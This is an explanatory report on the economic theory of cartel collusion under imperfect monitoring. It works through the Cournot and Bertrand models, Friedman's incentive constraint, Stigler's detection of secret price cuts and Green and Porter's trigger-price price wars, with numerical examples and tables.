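# Imperfect monitoring and price wars in the theory of collusion

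## What a cartel has to enforce: the basic model

In economics, collusion means that firms keep prices above the competitive level, or output below it, by open agreement or mutual understanding. Firms that do so by open agreement form a cartel. Collusion raises the group's profits, but it also gives each member a reason to cheat. A firm that cheats, by secretly cutting its price or producing more than its share, profits from the high price that the others maintain. The other members normally cannot sue it, because antitrust law usually bans explicit collusion, as *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), points out. Members therefore have to deter cheating through their own future conduct in the market.

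Cartel members often have to enforce their agreement with poor information. A member may see the market price or its own sales, which depend partly on what the other firms did and partly on chance. Such observations are called signals, and monitoring is imperfect when members see only signals of each other's actions. George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cutting was the main obstacle to collusion. In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter showed that bad luck alone can set off a price war, a period in which members drop the agreement and compete. Both arguments are easiest to follow from a simpler model in which every firm sees what the others do.

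### Why the agreement does not enforce itself

The model goes back to 1838, when the French mathematician Augustin Cournot imagined two owners of identical mineral springs who supply the same market. In the usual modern version, two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price equals 1 minus their total output. If they produce 0.4 together, the price is 0.6. Each firm's profit is its own output times the price.

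A single owner of both firms would produce 1/2 in total, sell at a price of 1/2 and earn 1/4. Two colluding firms can match this profit by producing 1/4 each, which earns them 1/8 each. But if one firm expects the other to stick to 1/4 and produces q itself, the price is 3/4 − q and its profit is q(3/4 − q), which is largest at q = 3/8. The price then falls to 3/8, the cheat's profit rises from 8/64 to 9/64, and its partner's falls from 8/64 to 6/64. Their combined profit falls, but the cheat still gains because it keeps all the revenue from its extra sales while its partner bears part of the fall in price.

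If both firms think this way, neither keeps producing 1/4. A firm's best output when its partner produces x is (1 − x)/2, so both firms are doing their best only when each produces 1/3. This is the one-shot equilibrium, in which each firm maximises its own profit in a single period without considering the future. It is the benchmark for "no collusion".

| Outputs | Price | Profits |
| --- | --- | --- |
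| Both collude (1/4 each) | 1/2 | 1/8 each (0.125) |
| One cheats (3/8 against 1/4) | 3/8 | 9/64 for the cheat (0.141), 6/64 for the partner (0.094) |
| One-shot equilibrium (1/3 each) | 1/3 | 1/9 each (0.111) |

Cournot wrote in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* that the joint-profit outcome "can only be maintained by means of a formal engagement". Without one, a producer can change its output "with a temporary benefit", the other then adjusts, and a series of such reactions carries both firms away from the monopoly price. Cournot's producers do not foresee these reactions. The modern theory of collusion starts with firms that do, and that may therefore decide the temporary benefit is not worth having.

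Firms can also compete by setting prices, which economists call Bertrand competition after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who reviewed Cournot's book in 1883. Bertrand objected that a seller who alone lowers his price takes all the buyers. In the example, two firms that both charge 1/2 earn 1/8 each, but a firm that charges slightly less than its rival earns nearly 1/4. The undercutting stops only when the price has fallen to cost, here zero, so both firms earn zero profit in the one-shot equilibrium. Textbooks present Cournot as the economist who had firms choose quantities and Bertrand as his critic on that point. Economists still use these labels, although Magnan de Bornier (1992), in *The “Cournot-Bertrand Debate”*, argues that the contrast misreads both men, since Cournot's sellers use price to control how much they sell.

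### How lost future profit can hold the agreement together

Now suppose the same two firms meet every period, with no known last period. Their discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and is higher for more patient firms. If a firm can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate R per period, δ equals 1/(1 + R).

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, worked out the classic way to use the future as a threat. Each firm produces its agreed share as long as everyone has done so, and after any cheating all firms go back to the one-shot equilibrium for good. In the example, a firm that keeps to the agreement earns 1/8 in every period. A firm that cheats earns 9/64 once and 1/9 in every period afterwards. Keeping to the agreement is the better plan if

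(1/8)/(1 − δ) ≥ 9/64 + (1/9) × δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 1/8 ≥ (1 − δ) × 9/64 + δ/9. Over a common denominator, the three profits are 72/576, 81/576 and 64/576, so the condition simplifies to 17δ ≥ 9. Collusion holds if δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

This inequality is an incentive constraint, which requires that the gain from cheating now be no larger than the future profit it puts at risk. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, write it in a form that fits any market: δ must be at least T/(T + D), where the temptation T is the one-period gain from cheating and the deterrence D is the profit lost in each later period. In the quantity model, T is 1/64 and D is 1/72, which gives 9/17 again. With price competition, T and D are both 1/8, so the threshold is 1/2. The two thresholds are close because price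 competition makes the gain from cheating eight times as large as in the quantity model and the punishment nine times as large.

The threshold is easy to meet. A δ of 9/17 corresponds to an interest rate of 89 percent per period, so if the firms choose their outputs monthly, almost any solvent business is patient enough. Collusion is harder to sustain with more members, since each has a smaller share to lose. In the quantity model the threshold rises to 4/7 with three firms and about 0.75 with ten. With price competition it is 1 − 1/n for n firms, or 0.90 with ten.

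Firms that fall short of the threshold can still collude for a smaller profit. If δ is 0.4, two firms in the quantity model cannot sustain 1/4 each, but they can sustain about 0.271 each and earn 0.124, almost the full 0.125. Near the joint optimum, a little extra output lowers joint profit only slightly, and here it cuts the gain from cheating nearly in half.

Firms can also punish harder. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.15/6.207 Networks Problem Set #9*, both firms respond to cheating by producing 3/8 each for one period before they settle at 1/3, which lowers the threshold for δ to about 0.39. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on implicit cartels, uses a harsher punishment. After any cheating, every firm floods the market for one period until the price is zero, and then all return to collusion. A firm that cheats gains 1/64 and loses 1/8 one period later, so a δ of 1/8 is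 enough. No firm has a reason to skip the flooding, because it could not earn anything that period whatever it produced, and skipping would bring on another round.

It is less clear whether firms would carry out such threats. Punishment also hurts the honest firm, which earns 1/9 instead of 1/8 under Friedman's scheme. After one firm cheats, both would gain by agreeing to overlook it, and a firm that expects this has little to deter it from cheating. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, show that in many games the possibility of renegotiation strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain. A penalty that falls only on the cheat avoids part of this problem. One such penalty is compensation, in which a member that sold more than its quota pays or buys from members that sold less than theirs.

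The constraint also does not determine which agreement the firms will reach. If they are patient enough, anything from no collusion to perfect collusion can be an equilibrium, and Overgaard and Møllgaard doubt that firms can settle on one of these without some form of communication. The 9/17 result therefore shows only what two firms could sustain.

### Why the basic model has no price wars

In the model so far, every firm immediately sees every other firm's output, which economists call perfect monitoring. If δ is above the threshold, nobody cheats, so nobody ever punishes. If δ is below it, the firms know this from the start and do not attempt full collusion. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, complained that incentives in such models are "so perfect that the deterrent mechanisms are never observed".

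Some real arrangements may come close to this. Green and Porter give the example of firms that divide a market by territory. A firm that took customers from a neighboring territory would be caught quickly, so none would try, and an outsider would see only stable local monopolies. They also mention bidding rings whose members take turns winning, as suppliers of high-voltage switchgear did with a "phases of the moon" system. In such a ring, everyone can see a low bid made out of turn.

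But cartels have price wars, and the basic model can explain them only as mistakes. The model also implies that collusion is hard to detect in price data. A steady price could come from a perfectly disciplined cartel or from a market with no cartel, and an outsider who does not know the firms' costs may be unable to tell which.

### When members cannot be sure who cheated

The simplest way to weaken monitoring is to delay it. Suppose a firm that cheats goes unnoticed for s extra periods, so that it earns 9/64 in each of s + 1 periods before the punishment begins. Overgaard and Møllgaard show that δ raised to the power s + 1 must then reach the old threshold of 9/17. If periods are months and cheating can stay hidden for a full year, δ must be at least 0.948 per month, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent a month. Most firms are still patient enough to meet this condition,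 but by a far smaller margin.

Suppose instead that the partners detect cheating immediately, but only with some probability. If they catch half of all cheating, the threshold in the example rises from 0.53 to 0.69. If they catch a tenth, it rises to 0.92.

Both variations assume that the members never accuse an innocent firm, but with a noisy signal they sometimes will. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output, plus a normally distributed shock with a standard deviation of 0.1. The price averages 0.5 when both firms collude and 0.375 when one of them produces 3/8, so a price of 0.42 could occur in either case. The firms have to agree on a trigger price, below which they start a price war, and any choice exposes them to two errors. A false alarm (a type I error in statistics) is a price war set off by chance when nobody cheated. Missed cheating is cheating that goes unpunished because the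 price happened to stay above the trigger.

| Trigger price | Chance of a false alarm in a period when nobody cheats | Chance of missing a cheat who produces 3/8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 31% | 23% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 40% |
| 0.30 | 2% | 77% |

Moving the trigger makes one error less likely and the other more likely, because both situations can produce the prices it reclassifies. Only a better signal reduces both errors. With the trigger midway between the two averages, each error has a probability of about 27 percent. Halving the standard deviation of the shock lowers both probabilities to about 11 percent.

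Missed cheating weakens the threat of punishment, and false alarms make it less profitable to keep to the agreement, because they start price wars even when no firm has cheated. Under Friedman's permanent punishment, even a false-alarm rate of 2 percent per period would end the cartel after 50 periods on average. This is one reason to consider temporary price wars, as Green and Porter do.

Could a cartel avoid false alarms altogether? Sometimes. Kosenok (2005), in *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring*, uses this same two-firm example with a shock that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −r and r and never falls outside. A price below 1/2 − r then proves that somebody overproduced, and the firms can collude fully without ever punishing by mistake. The danger is now the small cheat. A firm that produces slightly more than 1/4 will probably go unnoticed, and Kosenok finds that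 r must be no larger than δ/(36(1 − δ)) to make even that unprofitable. At δ = 9/17 the formula gives 1/32, an eighth of a colluding firm's output. (His text puts the figure at 1/36, slightly stricter than his own formula.)

This depends on the probability of very bad shocks dropping abruptly to zero at the limit. If it falls gradually instead, a tiny cheat brings a gain in proportion to its size and almost no extra risk, so full collusion fails. Kosenok argues that when any price can occur whatever the firms do, a firm would cheat if its partner never reacted to bad signals. The partner therefore has to react to some of them, even when they are due to chance.

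All of this assumes that the firms see the same signal, such as a shared market price, so that both know in the same period whether a price war is under way. If each firm sees only its own price or its own sales, one may have a terrible month while the other notices nothing. If the firm with the bad month believes that its partner has been honest, it should put the month down to bad luck and carry on, because the partner would see retaliation as unprovoked cheating. Kosenok cites work by Hitoshi Matsushima and Olivier Compte that finds a general class of such games in which no cooperation survives, and other work in which cooperation becomes possible again once the players can talk to each other.

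Kosenok's own model is a narrow exception. A firm that detects cheating raises its output to 1/3 in the next period, a jump large enough for the cheating firm to recognise through the noise, so both firms enter the punishment together. This strategy works for every δ from 9/17 upwards if r is at most 1/48, meaning each firm can estimate the other's output to within about 8 percent.

Price cuts can also happen when members see everything, including each other's actions. If demand rises and falls, a boom increases what a member can gain by cheating today without increasing what it stands to lose later. This tightens the incentive constraint, and Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued that a cartel may have to lower its price in a boom to keep its members from cheating.

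## Stigler: detecting secret price cuts from lost customers

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that the firms in an industry want to collude and asked why they so often fail. He argued that a cartel has to police its members, which is much easier in some markets than in others. A cartel that detects price cuts slowly, or misses many of them, has to either keep its price close to the competitive level, so that members gain little by cheating, or limit the agreement to the sales it can watch. Friedman's incentive constraint, published seven years later, expresses much the same idea as an inequality.

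Stigler thought the best way to police a cartel was to fix market shares, inspect everyone's output and require compensation from members that sold too much, as many legal cartels did. Assigning each buyer to a single seller works almost as well, unless buyers come and go or some sellers' customers grow much faster than others'. But both methods leave evidence for antitrust authorities, so he concentrated on firms that agree only on prices and must work out whether the others are charging the agreed prices.

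### Why secret price cuts go to large buyers

Only the buyers know for certain what they paid, and they are unreliable informants. A buyer may reveal a discount to get another seller to match it, but it will learn to keep quiet if it loses the discount each time it does so. Buyers also invent offers to test the sellers. A cheating seller can disguise a price cut as better terms, and if rivals find out, it can blame a disobedient subordinate.

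Even so, a discount to many buyers is hard to hide. Suppose some rival learns of each discount with probability p, independently of the others. If a firm gives the discount to n buyers, the chance that a rival learns of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01, this chance is 0.096 for 10 buyers, 0.634 for 100, and 0.99996 for 1,000.

A firm that wants to sell 10 percent more could probably escape notice by winning ten buyers who each take 1 percent of its output. If each buyer takes only 0.01 percent, the firm needs 1,000 of them, and some rival will almost certainly hear about the price cuts. The formula therefore protects only the prices charged to small buyers. Stigler expected sellers to keep to the agreed price for small retailers even while they cut prices to chain stores and industrial customers. The rest of his analysis excludes buyers that take less than about a third of a percent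 of a seller's output.

The argument depends on large discounts being about as easy to hide as small ones. If a discount to a large buyer were ten times as likely to leak, the chance of detection with ten buyers would be 0.65, and large buyers would offer no advantage. Large buyers do have more reason to keep a discount secret, because they lose more if it ends.

### How a firm infers cheating from its own losses

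A secret price cut is useful only if it wins business, so rivals can try to detect it from the customers they lose. But customers also change sellers for reasons unrelated to price. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare the problem to deciding whether a die is fair. In their example, 60 buyers each buy one unit a week and choose among six sellers by rolling a die. A seller averages ten sales a week with a standard deviation of 2.9, so a week with seven sales is not unusual. If a cheat took one sale a week from this seller, the cumulative loss would take about 33 weeks to reach two standard deviations of the seller's total sales over that period.

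Stigler assumed that most buyers are regular customers who usually return to the same seller. In a market with 10 sellers, 100 buyers and a 90 percent chance that a buyer returns, each seller has ten regular customers and expects to lose one of them in each round of purchases. The standard deviation of this loss is √(10 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 0.95. In his model a firm becomes suspicious when its loss is one standard deviation above the average, here 1.95 customers.

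The firm then looks at where its lost customers went. If 1.95 customers scatter at random over nine rivals, each rival gains 0.22 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The firm suspects any rival that gains more than the mean plus one standard deviation, or 0.655. An honest rival gains 0.111 in an ordinary round, so a cheat can take an extra 0.544 customers from this firm without arousing suspicion. That is 5.4 percent of the cheat's average sales of ten. If it does the same to all nine rivals, it sells 49 percent more, which Stigler rounds to about 50.

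Fractions of a customer make sense only as averages over many rounds, but the calculation works for any market of this type. With S sellers, B buyers and a probability r that a buyer returns, the undetected gain from each rival, as a share of average sales, is

[θ(1 − r) + √((S/B)(S − 2)(1 − r)(1 + θ))]/(S − 1), where θ = √(rS/((1 − r)B)).

The gain from each rival hardly changes with the number of sellers, so the total gain grows roughly in proportion to the number of rivals. The table is still based on 100 buyers and a 90 percent chance that a buyer returns.

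| Sellers | Undetected gain from each rival | Total over all rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.2% | 4% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 23% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 49% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 105% |

More buyers make cheating easier to detect, because random losses average out. With ten sellers, raising the number of buyers from 100 to 400 cuts a cheater's gain from each rival from 5.4 to 2.4 percent. Loyal buyers also help the cartel. If only 70 percent of customers return, the gain is 8.2 percent instead of 5.4. Stigler inferred that buyers have a reason to spread their purchases among several sellers even when all charge the same price, since this makes a secret discount harder to spot and therefore more likely.

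### What rivals can learn from loyal and new customers

A cheat may also use discounts to keep customers who would otherwise have left. Its rivals can look for this if they combine their records, because together they know how many of its customers came to them. Stigler assumed that they would suspect a seller only if it kept over two standard deviations more customers than normal. In the example, a seller normally keeps nine of its ten customers, and the threshold is 1.9 more customers, or 19 percent of its sales. A cheat could therefore keep all ten without arousing suspicion. Stigler concluded that this test would seldom be useful.

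New buyers are a third source of evidence. If ten new buyers enter the example market each year, each seller expects to win one, with a standard deviation of 0.95. If rivals again allow two standard deviations, a seller can win 1.9 more new buyers than its share, or 17 percent of its total sales, before they conclude that it has cut its price. This test also requires rivals to share information, since no single firm can see which seller won each new buyer.

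Stigler wrote that once new buyers arrive at a rate of 10 percent or more, a cheating firm can gain more from them than from its rivals' customers. This is true compared with the 5.4 percent it can take from one rival, but not compared with the 49 percent it can take from all nine.

### What firms gain by pooling information

Suppose the nine honest firms in the example compare their losses. Together they have 90 customers and expect to lose nine. The standard deviation is √(90 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 2.85, a much smaller share of the expected loss than when one firm expects to lose one customer with a standard deviation of 0.95. Only one seller is outside the group, so the group knows where its lost customers went. At one standard deviation, the cheat can take 2.85 extra customers, or 28.5 percent of its sales, instead of 49 percent. Stigler's text gives the figure as 28.9 percent, but his table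 has 28.5 and his formula gives 28.46.

A firm also gains information over time. The standard deviation of its customer losses is 95 percent of the expected loss in a single round, but only 27 percent over twelve rounds. Waiting helps little, however, where buyers sign contracts only every year or two, and the cheat keeps its gains in the meantime.

Pooling becomes expensive as the number of firms grows, and one of the firms supplying the figures may be the cheat. It is also legally risky. *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) explains that antitrust authorities regard exchanges of prices, costs or sales as anticompetitive because they make it easier for competitors to monitor each other. Exchanges of aggregate figures are legal, on the reasoning that a total does not identify the firm that cut its price.

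Economists have since disagreed about what the firms in Stigler's model can observe. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) interpret it as a model in which prices are private and every firm's sales are public, and later models with these features build on that interpretation. Carlton and Peltzman emphasise that each firm relies mainly on its own sales records, because frequent communication with rivals would raise the risk of prosecution. Stigler's own tests fall between these two interpretations, because a firm can examine its lost customers without its rivals' help but needs to know which rival gained them.

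### Where Stigler expected collusion to succeed or fail

Stigler predicted that collusion would always be more effective against buyers who report the prices offered to them fully and correctly. Governments do this when they open sealed bids in public and reveal each bidder's price and specifications, so a firm can cut its price secretly only by bribing the purchasing agent. Yet governments do not always pay collusive prices. Part of Stigler's explanation was that a government often buys too little of a product to repay the cost of organising a cartel.

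By the same reasoning, secrecy benefits buyers as a group. A buyer might like to know what its competitors pay, but if it can find out, the sellers probably can too. Carlton and Peltzman note that American railroads and trucking firms once had to charge published rates, and that after deregulation most freight moved at confidential, individually negotiated prices.

Collusion should be difficult where the important buyers keep changing. A company that puts up an office building may not build another for years, so the contractors who lost the job cannot tell whether the winner cut its price or would have won at the agreed price. Stigler thought only open bidding to a fixed specification could solve this problem in construction.

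Stigler extended the theory to competition in things other than price. For each, he asked whether firms can identify a policy that maximises their joint profit and whether they can see if others follow it. Firms can easily identify such a policy when lobbying for favourable legislation, but they have no clear basis for an agreement on "directions of research", which he put at the other extreme. Price usually falls in between, because sellers have many kinds of customers and have to agree on a whole structure of prices. Advertising, product quality and servicing may be easier to police than prices because they leave visible traces, while patent licensing and reciprocal purchasing are harder.

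### How the Herfindahl index comes out of the model

The Herfindahl index, H, is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in an industry. It is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal firms. Stigler derived it from the random variation in firms' sales. If N new customers arrive and each chooses a firm with probability equal to the firm's market share, s, the number a firm wins has a variance of Ns(1 − s). Since the shares sum to 1, the variances for all firms add up to N(1 − H).

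A higher H therefore means less random variation to conceal cheating. Six equal firms have an H of 0.167, and a merger of three of them raises it to 0.333, which lowers the total variance by a fifth. For customers who switch between existing sellers, Stigler obtained the same expression as an approximation, with the number of switching customers in place of N. However, only the result for new customers assumes that firms pool their information.

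Carlton and Peltzman point out that Stigler related H to the ease of detecting cheating but never showed that prices rise with H. Admirers of the article nevertheless preferred H to the older measure of concentration, the combined share of the four largest firms. Carlton and Peltzman suspect that this is how H came into the Justice Department's Merger Guidelines in 1982, when William Baxter, who admired Stigler's work, ran the Antitrust Division.

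### The evidence, including the 1939 steel discounts

Stigler described his evidence as fragments, and most of it concerns the number or size of sellers, which many other theories also connect with prices. In 53 cities in 1939, newspapers' advertising rates, adjusted for circulation, were about 5 percent above average where there was one evening paper and 5 percent below where there were two. Among 345 radio stations in 1961, advertising rates were only about 0.7 percent lower when a county had 10 percent more stations, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect. Stigler took such small differences as a sign that other factors matter as much as the number of sellers. That agrees with his theory, but the studies did not measure most of those factors.

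He also compared the profits of 17 industries from 1953 to 1957. Returns on shareholders' equity rose with H, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but he saw no relationship among industries with an H below 0.25. He admitted that this result supported any theory in which competition increases with the number of firms.

The steel data come closer to measuring secret price cutting. A Bureau of Labor Statistics survey recorded what buyers actually paid in the second quarter of 1939. Stigler compared these prices with list prices and with H for eight product classes, listed here in order of concentration.

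| Product | H (1938) | Average discount from list price | Standard deviation of prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold-rolled strip | 0.055 | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| Hot-rolled sheets | 0.090 | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| Cold-rolled sheets | 0.096 | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Cold-finished bars | 0.096 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Hot-rolled strip | 0.107 | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Merchant bars | 0.152 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Plates | 0.174 | 2.6% | 4.8% |
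| Structural shapes | 0.328 | 3.2% | 4.3% |

In Stigler's data, discounts tended to be smaller in more concentrated industries. The average discount was 6.5 percent in the five least concentrated classes and 2.3 percent in the three most concentrated, and the correlation between H and the discount was −0.46. Stigler wrote the opposite, that the more concentrated the industry, "the larger were the price reductions".

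The sentence is probably a slip, since the exceptions Stigler listed make sense only if discounts fall with concentration. For example, he described the prices of structural shapes as lower than the average relationship would suggest. Structural shapes had the highest H and a modest discount of 3.2 percent, so their price would be surprisingly high, not low, if discounts rose with concentration. His other two exceptions, hot-rolled strip and cold-finished bars, also fit a falling relationship.

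The steel data support the theory only weakly, since a correlation of −0.46 across eight products could easily be due to chance. Stigler put more weight on the 0.91 correlation between the average discount and the spread of prices, because he regarded the spread as a measure of how poorly informed the market was. But if some buyers get a discount and the rest pay the list price, larger discounts increase both the average discount and the spread, however well informed the market is.

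The survey's notes on large buyers are more informative. Very large steel consumers got bigger reductions than small ones, often because mills bid against each other for their orders. One firm, which bought more than 2 percent of all hot- and cold-rolled sheets in 1940, refused to disclose the prices it paid because it wanted to protect its suppliers. Stigler expected large buyers to behave this way, though large orders can earn discounts for reasons unrelated to cheating.

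Carlton and Peltzman conclude that Stigler's tests do not address the new part of his theory, which concerns information. Stigler expected better evidence from the lawsuits then pending over price fixing in electrical equipment. He thought they would show whether prices were higher and less dispersed in public bidding than in private negotiation, and whether price cutting increased as the number of buyers fell.

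### What happens after a firm detects cheating

Stigler says little about punishment, except that the other firms will match a price cut once they know about it, unless the cheat withdraws it. He does not say how low prices would go, how long they would stay there, or how the firms would return to the agreement. In terms of the incentive constraint, he measures the extra sales a firm can make before anyone suspects it, which are part of the temptation to cheat, but not the future profit the firm puts at risk. His model therefore ranks markets by how easy it is to cheat, but does not give the highest price a cartel could sustain.

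He also does not consider how often firms would wrongly suspect each other. In the example with ten sellers, an honest firm that expects to lose one of its ten customers will lose two or more in about 26 percent of rounds by chance alone. Some rival must then have gained at least one of them, which exceeds the limit of 0.655 and gives the firm grounds for suspicion. With ten such firms, the chance that at least one is suspicious after any round is about 95 percent, even if nobody has cheated. If every suspicion led to lower prices, the cartel would hardly ever charge its agreed price.

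As with a trigger price, a stricter standard of proof means fewer false alarms but more missed cheating. To choose a standard, the firms have to know how much a price war would cost them. They also need a reason to fight one, because an honest firm that matches its rival's suspected discount gives up profit on its own loyal customers, even though it may have lost sales that month only by chance.

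In the obvious reading of the article, Green and Porter wrote, the cartel is a "policeman" that has to punish members from time to time because they do cheat. They preferred to read it as the firms' problem of designing an arrangement that gives each of them enough reason not to cheat in the first place. Carlton and Peltzman see only two outcomes in Stigler's account. Either the agreement holds, or the firms expect it to fail and never make it. They add that he had the elements needed for a third, in which firms charge a high price for a while, then compete, and later return to the high price.

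## Green and Porter: price wars that start without cheating

Green and Porter modelled firms that alternate between high prices and open competition. These firms know that the signal they watch is noisy, and they decide in advance how to respond when it is bad.

### The model and its incentive constraint

Several firms sell the same product. In each period, every firm chooses an output that the others cannot see. All the firms see the market price, which depends on total output and on a demand shock that no firm observes directly. The firms agree on a restrained output for each member, a trigger price and the length of a price war. They keep to the restrained outputs until the price falls below the trigger. They then produce their one-shot equilibrium outputs for the agreed number of periods, regardless of the price, before returning to the restrained outputs.

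Green and Porter admitted that these assumptions fit few industries. Conditions must be stable enough for the firms to form accurate expectations. Output must be the only thing they choose, so that they cannot divide the market or punish one suspect without hurting everyone. They must know each other's costs and see the same signal. The signal must be noisy, which rules out industries where firms compete for a few large contracts at public auctions. Green and Porter assumed an explicit agreement, because firms would be unlikely to settle on such a detailed scheme without talking.

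Suppose one firm produces q in collusive periods while its partners keep to their agreed outputs. Let π(q) be its expected profit in such a period, F(q) the chance that the price falls below the trigger, π₀ its profit in the one-shot equilibrium, δ the discount factor and T the number of periods in a war. (Green and Porter write T − 1 for the length of a war.) The firm's expected value at the start of a collusive period is

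V = π(q) + (1 − F(q)) δV + F(q) [(δ + δ² + … + δ^T) π₀ + δ^(T+1) V].

The three terms are today's profit, the value of carrying on if the price holds, and the value of a war followed by renewed collusion. Solving for V gives

V = π₀/(1 − δ) + (π(q) − π₀)/(1 − δ + (δ − δ^(T+1)) F(q)).

A colluding firm expects to earn what it would without collusion, plus an extra profit that shrinks as price wars become longer or more likely.

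Each firm chooses q to make V as large as possible, so the agreement holds only if the agreed output is that choice. The first-order condition, which requires that a tiny change in output leave V unchanged, comes to

π′(q) = F′(q) × C, where C = (δ − δ^(T+1)) × (V − π₀/(1 − δ)).

In the incentive constraint for a noisy market, the left side is the profit from a little extra output today. The right side is the resulting increase in the chance of a war, multiplied by C, the present value a firm loses when a war starts.

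The two-firm market from the start of the report illustrates Green and Porter's model. They multiply the price by a random shock, but adding a normally distributed shock, as before, makes the calculation easier. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.05, half the earlier figure, δ is 0.99, and a war lasts ten periods. The firms can then sustain the joint optimum, an output of 1/4 each, with a trigger price of about 0.444. If one firm produces an extra 0.001, it gains about 0.00025 in that period, but the chance of a war rises by 0.43 percentage points. Since a war costs each firm 0.058, the expected loss is also about 0.00025, and the extra output is not worth producing.

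The price nevertheless falls below 0.444 by chance in 13 percent of collusive periods. The firms spend 57 percent of all periods in price wars, and each earns an average of 0.117 per period instead of 0.125.

### Why firms fight although nobody has cheated

In this equilibrium no firm ever produces more than its share, and every firm can work this out because each knows the others' costs and incentives. When the price falls low enough to start a price war, the firms therefore know that demand was weak and that no one cheated.

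Green and Porter gave two reasons why firms fight a price war even when none of them has cheated. First, all firms play the one-shot equilibrium during a war, so a firm that expects the others to expand their output can do no better than expand its own. Second, if the firms jointly ignored low prices because no firm had cheated, they would no longer lose anything by overproducing, so restraint would stop being worthwhile.

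The second reason explains why the firms would want to commit to fighting, but not why they would carry out the threat once the price has fallen. Critics later focused on this gap.

Green and Porter's model also gave economists a new way to interpret a price that falls sharply, stays low and then recovers with no visible change in cost or demand. This pattern can come from a stable cartel that uses price wars to deter cheating. Economists had usually suspected either an attack on a new entrant or a cartel that had collapsed and formed again. Some concluded that governments need not intervene in such markets, since competition kept returning. In a stable cartel of the kind Green and Porter describe, the alternation between collusion and price wars may even help an investigator detect it.

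Green and Porter illustrated the pattern with a trade association that sends its members weekly prices. If the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 percent of collusive weeks and a war lasts ten weeks, the industry has about one war a year. They chose these figures because they were close to Porter's estimates for the railroad cartel of the 1880s.

### A version with two firms that set prices

Jean Tirole's 1988 textbook, *The Theory of Industrial Organization*, adapts the argument to firms that set prices and see only their own sales. Nilssen derives the result step by step in *Dynamic oligopoly theory*, a set of University of Oslo lecture slides.

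Two firms make the same product at the same unit cost, and all buyers go to the cheaper one. In each period, there is no demand with probability a. Otherwise the firms can together earn the monopoly profit M, or M/2 each if they charge the same price. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether there were no buyers or its rival undercut it.

Both firms charge the monopoly price until at least one of them sells nothing. They then charge a price equal to cost for T periods, earning no profit, and return to the monopoly price. Both always know when to start a price war, which avoids the problem of firms seeing different signals. If there were no buyers, both firms sold nothing, and if one firm undercut the other, it knows that its rival sold nothing.

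Let V be a firm's value when the firms are colluding and W its value at the start of a war. Then

V = (1 − a)(M/2 + δV) + aδW, and W = δ^T V.

A firm that undercuts its rival slightly earns M instead of M/2 if there is demand, but it makes a war certain. Its value is (1 − a)M + δW. Cheating does not pay if V is at least this large, which simplifies to

δ(V − W) ≥ M/2.

The loss from a war, discounted by one period, must cover the half of the monopoly profit that a cheat would take from its rival. The equations for V and W give V = (1 − a)(M/2)/(1 − (1 − a)δ − aδ^(T+1)). Substituting this into the condition and rearranging yields

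2(1 − a)δ + (2a − 1)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1.

If demand never fails and wars last forever, the condition reduces to δ ≥ 1/2, the threshold for two price-setting firms with perfect monitoring. If a is 1/2 or more, no war length satisfies it. If a is below 1/2, longer wars make it easier to satisfy, but even a permanent war is enough only if 2(1 − a)δ is greater than 1.

Longer wars also reduce V, so the firms should choose the shortest war that deters cheating. The table gives the results for a discount factor of 0.9. The last column compares V with what the firms would earn if they charged the monopoly price in every period.

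| Chance of no demand (a) | Shortest war that works (T) | Share of periods at war | Loss of collusive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2 | 9% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 17% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 43% | 38% |
| 0.40 | 8 | 76% | 67% |
| 0.44 | 25 | 92% | 79% |

For a = 0.1, the left side of the condition is 0.972 with a war of one period and 1.037 with a war of two, so a war must last at least two periods to deter cheating. The firms then collude for ten periods on average and fight for two, so they are at war in one period out of six. A permanent war would also deter cheating, but it would cost them 47 percent of the collusive value instead of 15. When a is above 4/9, or about 0.44, no war, however long, deters cheating.

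More patient firms need shorter price wars to sustain collusion. When demand fails a quarter of the time, firms with a discount factor of 0.9 need wars of three periods. Nilssen shows that firms with a discount factor of 0.75 need four, so they spend half their time at war.

This example has only one of the two monitoring errors, false alarms. A cheat takes all of its rival's customers, so no cheating goes unnoticed, and all the profit lost to imperfect monitoring is lost through false alarms. Garrod and Olczak extend the same kind of inference to firms of unequal capacity. Each firm compares its sales with its own trigger level, the most it could sell if a rival undercut it or another firm. All the firms can then tell when at least one of them has fallen below its level, even though each sees only its own sales.

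### How much restraint to ask for

Green and Porter took the agreed outputs, the trigger price and the length of a price war as given. In *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (1981, published 1983), Porter asked which combination is best for the firms. He found that they should generally produce more than the output that maximises their joint profit in a single period. Greater restraint makes cheating more tempting, so the firms need more frequent or longer wars to enforce it.

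In the two-firm market with ten-period wars, the trigger that supports full restraint does much worse than the best one.

| | Full restraint | Best trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output per firm | 0.250 | 0.274 |
| Trigger price | 0.444 | 0.374 |
| Chance of a war after a collusive period | 13% | 5.7% |
| Share of periods at war | 57% | 36% |
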